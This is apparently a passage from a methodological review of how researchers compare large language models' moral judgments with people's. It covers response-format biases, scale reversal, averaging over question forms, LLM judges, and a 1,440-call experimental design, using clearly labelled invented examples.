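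When rewording changes a question's meaning, the answers should change too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* found that models' answers changed too little. Its 30 reworded scenarios described different acts from the originals. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), while those of four models moved by 0.42 to 1.25 points. People rated taking a shortcut to win a marathon at −2.51 and running on the course to win it at 1.22. A small version of GPT-4 rated them −3.8 and −3.9.

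More natural changes produce shifts of similar size in models and people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added a morally relevant detail to dilemmas about breaking a rule, for example by making the hostages the respondent's own family. They tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. The details made people 8 to 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule, and most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points. However, people reacted most to a family tie and least to an explicit greater good, while the greater good had the largest effect on most models. The models' shifts on individual scenarios correlated only weakly with people's, at .28 to .50 for GPT-4o mini, and with 20 scenarios a correlation below about .45 can't be distinguished from zero.

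Whether models are more sensitive than people therefore depends on what changes. They usually react more than people do to changes in layout. Their reaction to changes in meaning may be too weak, about the right strength, or directed at the wrong details, depending on the model and on how natural the altered scenarios are.

### A reported match

The best-known match between a model's moral ratings and people's is the correlation of .95 that Dillion and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* repeated the comparison on 30 of the original 464 scenarios and found correlations of .97 for GPT-3.5 and .99 for GPT-4. As in the 2023 study, the researchers showed each model sample scenarios with ratings before the one to be rated. They repeated each query ten times and varied the order of the items for people, but they report no version with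 the scale reversed.

These 30 items make a high correlation easy to achieve. People's average ratings fall into two tight clusters, with 16 acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and 14 acts between −3.5 and −2.0. A respondent who rated every good act 4 and every bad act −4 would also correlate with people at about .99. The result therefore shows that the models separate good acts from bad ones, but it does not show that they rate acts within each group as people do. GPT-4's ratings were on average about 0.9 points more extreme than people's, a difference that correlation does not measure. The full set of 464 also includes milder acts, so separating good acts from bad ones probably explains less of the original .95 correlation.

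Reversing the scale would be unlikely to make a capable model confuse shaking a baby with rescuing a kitten, so the finding that models sort such acts correctly would probably hold. It could well change how far their ratings are from people's. The larger conclusion drawn from the correlation, that models might replace participants, is more vulnerable to new content than to a new format. On the altered scenarios, the correlation fell to .46 for GPT-3.5 and .64 for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of this fall occurred because people's average ratings varied much less on the altered scenarios (a standard deviation of 1.3, against 2.9). With errors of unchanged size, that difference would have lowered a correlation of .97 to about .83. Confusing wording may explain some of the rest.

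Memory is another possible source of the match, because the scenarios and human ratings came from earlier studies that may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out for a survey of Baltimore residents by registering GPT-4.1's predictions before anyone had answered the questions. The model answered 22 new questions as 1,271 simulated residents. Its average answers ranked the questions much as people's did, with a correlation of .71, compared with .98 between two random halves of the human sample. The simulated residents also varied less than real ones. The .71 shows that some agreement remains when the model cannot have seen the answers, but it is not a corrected version of the .95, because these questions concerned different matters, such as walking and local businesses.

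### A reported mismatch

Kirgis found that most models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did in a 2015 survey, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty. The models rated the 116 vignettes one at a time on a five-point scale, and Kirgis does not report reversing the scale or using an attention check.

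A tendency to favour one end of the scale could not produce this pattern, because it would move all six foundations in the same direction. The study's two scoring rules do not explain it either. xAI's models and most of OpenAI's were scored with the same rule, which can only lower a rating, yet OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings on loyalty, while xAI's rated breaches of social norms at least as severely as people did.

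A difference in how much of the scale models use is a more serious possibility. Suppose a model agrees with people about the order of all the vignettes but spreads its ratings further from the midpoint:

$$\text{model's rating} = 2 + 1.5 \times (\text{people's rating} - 2)$$

Suppose a model stretches the scale, so that when people rate care violations 3 on average and loyalty violations 1.5, it rates them 3.5 and 1.25. The model would seem to overvalue care and undervalue loyalty, which Kirgis would read as a liberal slant. This explanation fits the fact that people rated violations of physical care as worse than violations of loyalty in the vignettes that Wasson and colleagues used. It also fits the fact that most of Kirgis's models rated breaches of social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, at about zero. Comparing a model's ratings of care and loyalty vignettes that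 people consider equally wrong would show whether the slant is real.

The conclusion that larger and newer models move further from people is the most likely to change. Flat or hesitant answers put a weak model near the middle of a rating scale, where the human averages often are, and better models lose this accidental match. In a balanced Moral Machine experiment, the same weakness has the opposite effect, because a model that picks cases by their number rather than their content shows no preferences and ends up far from people. Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger models were closer to people there. The same weakness in small models could therefore contribute to both trends. This is a conjecture, and the older models in Kirgis's study, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are more capable than those that failed the Norwegian attention check.

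### Differences that survive a change of format

A model may still have an underlying moral tendency even if format changes its answers. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) came close to concluding that earlier models had none, after finding that their near-random answers lacked the statistical signals found in human populations.

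Sauter and Schirmer obtained a clearer result with moral dilemmas and more recent models. They averaged each model's choices over three forms of the question, both orders of the two actions and ten repeats. For 19 of 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%, and for many newer ones it was below 25%. Choices that depend only on an option's position or label come out at 50% in such an average. If these make up a share $f$ of a model's answers to a dilemma, and the model breaks the rule with overall probability $p$, then

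$$p \ge \frac{f}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f \le 2p$$

At a probability of 25%, position and label can decide at most half of the answers, and at 10% they can decide at most a fifth. The remaining answers must depend on something in the options themselves, but it need not be respect for rules. In one dilemma the choices are "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader", so a preference for inaction would give the same result, and swapping the order of the choices would not remove that preference's effect.

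In the Norwegian data, Gemma 4 scored 34.7 on care with the original scale and 33.0 averaged over both directions, which implies about 31.3 with the scale reversed. People average 26.7, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The direction of the scale therefore accounts for part of the excess, but the model scores more than one standard deviation above the human average either way. The remaining gap could come from training that rewards caring replies, or from a tendency to answer as an assistant should rather than as a person would.

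Kirgis found the same emphasis on care and fairness using a different instrument, another language and mostly other companies' models, so format alone is less likely to explain it. The results conflict on purity, also called sanctity. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7, against 20.0 for Norwegians, and this gap also remained after averaging over both scale directions, whereas Kirgis found that models gave sanctity less weight than people did. Kirgis tested no Qwen models, so the conflict may come from differences between models rather than formats.

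## How can the comparison with people be made fair?

Researchers disagree about which version of a moral survey to give a model when comparing its answers with people's. Some keep the exact wording and answer format that the human participants saw. Others adapt the format to cancel out model biases that people may not share, such as a preference for the letter B. Researchers who rely on published human data have to choose between giving the model the same survey people took and adapting the format so that the model's answers are easier to trust.

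### The original survey or an adapted one

Published human answers are responses to particular words in a particular format, so a researcher who changes the format for the model is no longer comparing answers to the same question. Keeping the original wording and format also prevents the researcher from rewording an item until the model looks better or worse. *AI Psychometrics* kept both for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and describes this approach as more standardized and systematic than earlier studies that asked models questions such as "Should I kill people?"

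Identical questions can still measure different things in people and models. The models in *AI Psychometrics* put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did, a pattern usually associated with conservatives. Kirgis's models showed nearly the opposite pattern on the vignettes. Flat answers, meaning the same rating for every question, could explain the conservative-looking profile. Someone who answers 4 to every question on the Norwegian questionnaire scores above the average Norwegian on loyalty, authority and purity, and below the average on care and fairness. *AI Psychometrics* compared models with a different human sample, so flat answers may not explain its results, but average scores alone can't distinguish a flat respondent from a conservative one.

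Andersen and Dichas cite a more general warning from Peereboom and colleagues that a questionnaire designed for people may not measure the same trait in a model, or any trait at all. Scherrer and colleagues avoided such questionnaires. In their view, surveys about traits or abstract rules assume that the respondent has agency, and researchers dispute whether language models have it. They instead wrote scenarios resembling requests for advice, so they had no human choices to compare with the models' answers on their 680 ambiguous scenarios.

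Adapting the format only for the model creates a different problem. In this invented example, people and a model answer the same dilemma in two formats.

| Share endorsing the sacrifice | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer in the original format | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Both answer in the adapted format | 56% | 55% | −1 point |
| Model in the adapted format, people in the original | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

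Many studies make the comparison in the last row, including the Greatest Good Benchmark, which reverses the scale for models but not for people. The row's 5-point gap is the sum of a real difference of −1 point in the adapted format and the 6 points by which that format would have shifted people's answers.

Testing people again in the adapted format makes the comparison fair. This need not take much longer than the original survey, because each participant can answer one randomly assigned version of each dilemma, rather than all eight while remembering the earlier ones. Averaging over participants cancels a preference for the first option, just as averaging over a model's replies does. If 400 people are divided equally among the eight versions, the standard error of their overall percentage on one dilemma is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

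Testing a model in the original format as well takes little extra effort. Alongside the many adapted versions of each question, Huang included one that keeps the closing question used by Cheung's team. If the gap between the model's answers and people's is about the same in both formats, the choice of format hardly matters. If the gap differs, as it does in the table, the original format shows only whether the model's answers would pass for people's on this survey. The adapted format, with people tested again, is the better guide to whether the model's moral judgments differ from people's.

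### Averaging over forms of a question

Scherrer and colleagues developed an early method for adapting the format. They start from the fact that a model can express one choice in many ways. It can write "B", repeat the text of the action, or explain what it would do. They define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the replies that choose a given action:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

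Here $x$ is the scenario as worded in the prompt, $s$ is a possible reply, and $c(a)$ is the set of replies that mean "I choose action $a$". Nobody can list all the possible replies, so the researchers sampled ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones, then sorted them with their matching rules.

They then averaged over their six forms of the question (three phrasings, each in both orders). The result, the marginal action likelihood, is

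$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(z)\, p(a \mid z(x))$$

where $z(x)$ is the scenario in form $z$ and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form. Each form had a weight of one sixth. Scherrer and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose these weights themselves, since nobody knows how often users phrase a question in each way, and that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

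An average of 50% can come from a model that is undecided or from one that always picks the first option. To tell these apart, the researchers calculate two further numbers from the entropy $H$, which is 0 when a model always chooses the same action and 1 when it chooses each of two actions half the time. Question-form entropy (QF-E) measures uncertainty within a form, and question-form consistency (QF-C) measures agreement between forms. With equal weights, they can be written as

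$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z} H(p_z), \qquad \text{QF-C} = 1 - \big(H(\bar{p}) - \text{QF-E}\big)$$

where $p_z$ is the distribution of choices in form $z$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average distribution. The table applies these measures to three invented models whose answers depend only on the order of the actions.

| Model | Chooses action 1 when it comes first | Chooses action 1 when it comes second | Average | QF-E | QF-C |
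|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards action 1 | 95% | 55% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

In the 2023 study, six of the smallest models seemed unusually uncertain on scenarios with an obviously better action, but for different reasons. Three from OpenAI were confident within each form but gave contradictory answers when the order or template changed. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain in every form. These models are long out of date, but the measures work for any model, given enough replies. With only five or ten replies per form, chance alone makes answers look less consistent across forms than they are.

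When a model has low entropy and low consistency, its answer to each wording of a question seems nearly certain, but the answer changes with the wording. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is hard to interpret. Its average answer depends mostly on which question forms the researcher included.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also tested a method with no printed answers. The model reads the dilemma and says in its own words what it would do. A second model, the judge, then records which of the two courses of action the first model chose, with separate categories for unclear choices and refusals.

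Huang collected 23,035 answers from 21 of the 23 model configurations, using 12 versions of the instruction. Judges from two model families both found a clear choice in 97.5% of the answers. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer made a clear choice, not which choice it made. Changing the order or labels of the categories in the judge's prompt never reversed a recorded choice. The written decisions also closely tracked the models' ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

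These results make free text a serious alternative to yes/no questions. However, the 97.5% figure does not show how often models would commit to an answer if they could freely hedge, because at least one of the 12 instructions told the model that it had to decide and should name a single course of action.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model writes that it would divert the trolley only if it were certain that nobody could warn the workers. If the dilemma doesn't mention a warning, this answer is conditional, but both judges might record it as a decision to divert. One of the two judge families comes from the same company as several of the tested models, which makes shared tendencies more likely. Huang checked difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels and found that the recorded direction was mostly correct, but no second person repeated this check.

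The way a judge handles conditional answers can change the result, even if the judge never mistakes one course of action for the other. The way refusals are coded can also change it. A study should therefore report how many answers were unclear and have people read a sample of them.

The 0.87 correlation cannot rule out a constant gap between the written decisions and the ratings, because such a gap would not change it. The human choice rates for these dilemmas come from closed questions, so a fair comparison would also need people to write out their decisions and the same judge to read them. The judge might still find more unclear answers among people's short, hurried replies than among a chatbot's tidy paragraphs, and that difference could be mistaken for a moral one.

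### Fixing the format before seeing the match

QSTN, the open-source software by Kreutner and colleagues, makes it practical to compare many formats. Researchers can use it to reverse or shuffle the options, change the labels, remove a "don't know" option, add or remove the midpoint of a scale, and introduce typing errors or paraphrases. They can obtain answers by reading token probabilities, restricting the reply to valid options, classifying free text afterwards, or asking the model to state a probability for every option. A version with a graphical interface requires no programming.

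Kreutner and colleagues tested the software on political surveys, with more than 40 million simulated responses, and judged formats by how closely the simulated answers matched people's. This makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is circular for testing whether a model resembles people, because the format is chosen to make the resemblance as close as possible.

The choice of format can also change which model seems most human. On the questions about warm or cool feelings toward social groups, Gemma 3 12B ranked ninth of ten models in matching the answers of human subgroups when it got one question per conversation, and third when it got all the questions at once. If each developer could pick the format for its own model, a model's rank would partly depend on how well its developer searched for a favorable format. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main format before they look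 at the human data, or by testing several formats and publishing all the results.

Kreutner and colleagues recommend asking all questions at once by default when the prompt includes a long description of the respondent, but say researchers should check this choice for their own model and task. The check is essential for moral questionnaires because that format worked so badly on the Norwegian one.

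### Checking whether the right details matter

Even a perfectly balanced response format doesn't show why a model gives the same answer as people. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A match between a model's survey answers and people's is evidence of moral performance.

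Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, explains its recommendations in an article by UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Models' training data probably included the standard dilemmas along with people's answers and commentary, so evaluations need new questions that a model cannot answer from memory. Each scenario should appear in different wordings and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open form. Researchers should also vary the details of a scenario, both those that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no moral difference.

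OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the roadmap, adds that each variant should change only one detail, such as the age of the person affected or the consequences of a mistake. Otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the answer.

This suggests comparing how much models' and people's answers change when details are added, as well as the answers themselves. For example, people's approval of a lie might rise by 30 points if the lie is for a surprise party and stay the same if it is told on a Tuesday. A model whose approval rises by 30 points for the party and 25 for the Tuesday would match people on the party, but it may be responding to any added detail. The study by Sauter and Schirmer covers half of such a test, because it added morally relevant details to dilemmas for both models and people.

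New scenarios have no published human answers, so anyone following the roadmap must collect them and decide whom to ask. Moral views vary across cultures, so a sample from one country can show only whether a model resembles people there. The researchers suggest that the field may eventually need a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar share the concern about performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, they argue that existing evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments, which may be a poor test of the moral reasoning a deployed system needs. Their objection is to what researchers conclude from a match, so it would remain even if response format had no effect on models' answers.

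### A plan with 1,440 calls

The following plan applies these ideas to one model and 18 dilemmas, the number in Huang's main results. In each dilemma, one course of action is a sacrifice for the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. The question asks whether the model approves of the sacrifice or whether it opposes it. "Yes" comes first or second in the list of answers, and either A or B stands for "yes". Two polarities, two orders and two label mappings make eight forms, the same crossed design that Huang used to separate the causes of inconsistent answers. With ten repeats, the total is

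$$18 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 10 = 1{,}440 \text{ calls}$$

Every call starts a new conversation at temperature 1. The researcher first codes each reply as endorsing or rejecting the sacrifice, so "yes" to approving it and "no" to opposing it both count as endorsements. The table shows invented results for one dilemma.

| Endorsements in 10 replies | "Yes" first, A = yes | "Yes" first, B = yes | "No" first, A = yes | "No" first, B = yes |
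|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of the sacrifice? | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Do you oppose the sacrifice? | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The model endorses the sacrifice in 48 of 80 replies, or 60%. A study that used only one form would have reported between 20% and 100%, depending on the form. The model also leans towards answering "no", as it endorses the sacrifice in 40% of replies when endorsing it requires a "yes" and 80% when endorsing it requires a "no".

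If some replies are missing, the researcher should average within each form first, then over the eight forms, and then over the dilemmas:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{f=1}^{8}\hat{p}_{if}, \qquad \hat{G} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\left(\hat{p}_i - h_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{p}_{if}$ is the share of valid replies that endorse the sacrifice in dilemma $i$ and form $f$, $h_i$ is the human share for that dilemma, and $\hat{G}$ is the average gap between the model and people. Averaging in this order gives each form and dilemma the same weight, however many replies were unusable. The researcher should also publish the 18 separate gaps or their average absolute size, because a model that is 20 points above the human share on half the dilemmas and 20 points below it on the rest has an average gap of zero.

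The uncertainty of $\hat{G}$ should be estimated from how much the gap varies between dilemmas. Suppose the average gap is 8 points and the 18 gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then $20/\sqrt{18}$, or 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18. A researcher who treated the 1,440 replies as independent would get a standard error of about 1.3 points and an interval from 5 to 11. They would then wrongly report a clear difference from people.

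Increasing the repeats per form from 10 to 100 would reduce the standard error over dilemmas only from 4.7 to about 4.5 points, because the extra calls add no information about other dilemmas. Doubling the dilemmas to 36 and keeping ten repeats would reduce it to 3.3 points. The narrower calculation is justified only for claims about these 18 dilemmas and eight forms.

Huang also calculates uncertainty over dilemmas, but the count of 18 somewhat overstates the number of independent cases because the dilemmas come from only 12 stories. Several are versions of the same story, one in which the sacrifice requires action and another in which it requires inaction. If a model treats related versions alike, they provide less information than separate stories would. A safer estimate of the uncertainty would keep all versions of a story together.

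Ten repeats may be more than the plan needs. For Huang's ratings, chance differences between repeats typically accounted for only about 10% of the variation between forms, and in 40% of cases all repeats of a question gave the same rating. Yes/no answers may vary more, but five repeats with each of two pairs of verbs, such as "approve/oppose" and "support/reject", would take the same 1,440 calls and would show how much the answers depend on the choice of verbs.

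To include the original survey, the researcher would add its exact question as a ninth form, which would take 180 more calls, and analyse it separately. Adding two more versions, one with a morally relevant change and one with an irrelevant change, would triple the main part of the plan to 4,320 calls.

### What the plan cannot remove

| Step | Distortion it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
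| Both orders | A steady preference for the first or last option | Answers that depend on order contain no opinion, and pull the average towards 50% |
| Both label mappings | A steady preference for A or B | Mistakes in matching a letter to its meaning |
| Both polarities | A steady lean towards "yes" or "no" | A preference for inaction, unless the dilemmas also vary which course requires action |
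| Ten repeats | Much of the chance variation | Every systematic bias |
| Equal weight for forms and dilemmas | Distortion from uneven numbers of valid replies | Refusals that depend on what the model would have answered |
| People answer the same eight forms | Differences caused by the original human format | Differences in how people and models understand the story |

Even the distortions in the middle column cancel completely only if they shift the two versions equally far in opposite directions. Percentages often don't shift equally, because they can't go above 100. In the earlier example of a lean towards "no", a model with a stance of 0.4 would endorse a course 88% of the time without the lean. With the lean, it endorses the course 73% of the time when asked whether it approves and 95% when asked whether it opposes, an average of 84%. If the lean were three times as strong, the two figures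 would be 27% and 99%, and the average would fall to 63%.

If two formats are biased in the same direction, averaging their results can't remove the bias. A model whose unbiased rate is 60% might score 66% in one format and 70% in another, and the average of 68% is further from 60% than the first score. Andersen and Dichas accordingly do not claim that their average over the two scale directions is closer to the truth than either result alone. Readers therefore need to see the separate results as well as the average.

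### What to report

A table like the following, here with invented entries, would let readers judge the plan's result and repeat it.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Average gap from people, with the interval over dilemmas | +8 points (−2 to 18) |
| Spread across forms | Average endorsement from 41% to 72% |
| Valid-response rate before any follow-up | 95%, similar in every dilemma |
| Gap if every non-answer counts as rejection, then as endorsement | +5 and +10 points |
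| Model version, dates and means of access | Full identifier, 1–3 September 2026, direct programming interface |
| Temperature | 1, set by the researcher |
| Reasoning | High setting, with a median of 700 reasoning tokens |
| Human reference sample | 400 adults in one country, 50 per form |

The interval and the refusal bounds describe different problems, so neither can replace the other. More dilemmas would narrow the interval but not the bounds. The bounds in the table assume 58% endorsement among valid replies and 50% among people.

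A model's public name is often not enough to identify which version a researcher tested. Of the ten models in Huang's study, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a date in its identifier. Scherrer and colleagues recorded when they sent their queries because companies can change a hosted model during a study. Researchers who know the query date can also check for such a change later by repeating a few of the questions.

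How a model is accessed can affect its answers as much as which version is used. Huang first tested Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added some context, then repeated the test with direct requests. The model's stances on the dilemmas correlated at only about 0.70 between the two tests and differed by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang excluded the data from the client program. A researcher who had used only that program, and reported only the model's name, would have had no way to notice the difference.
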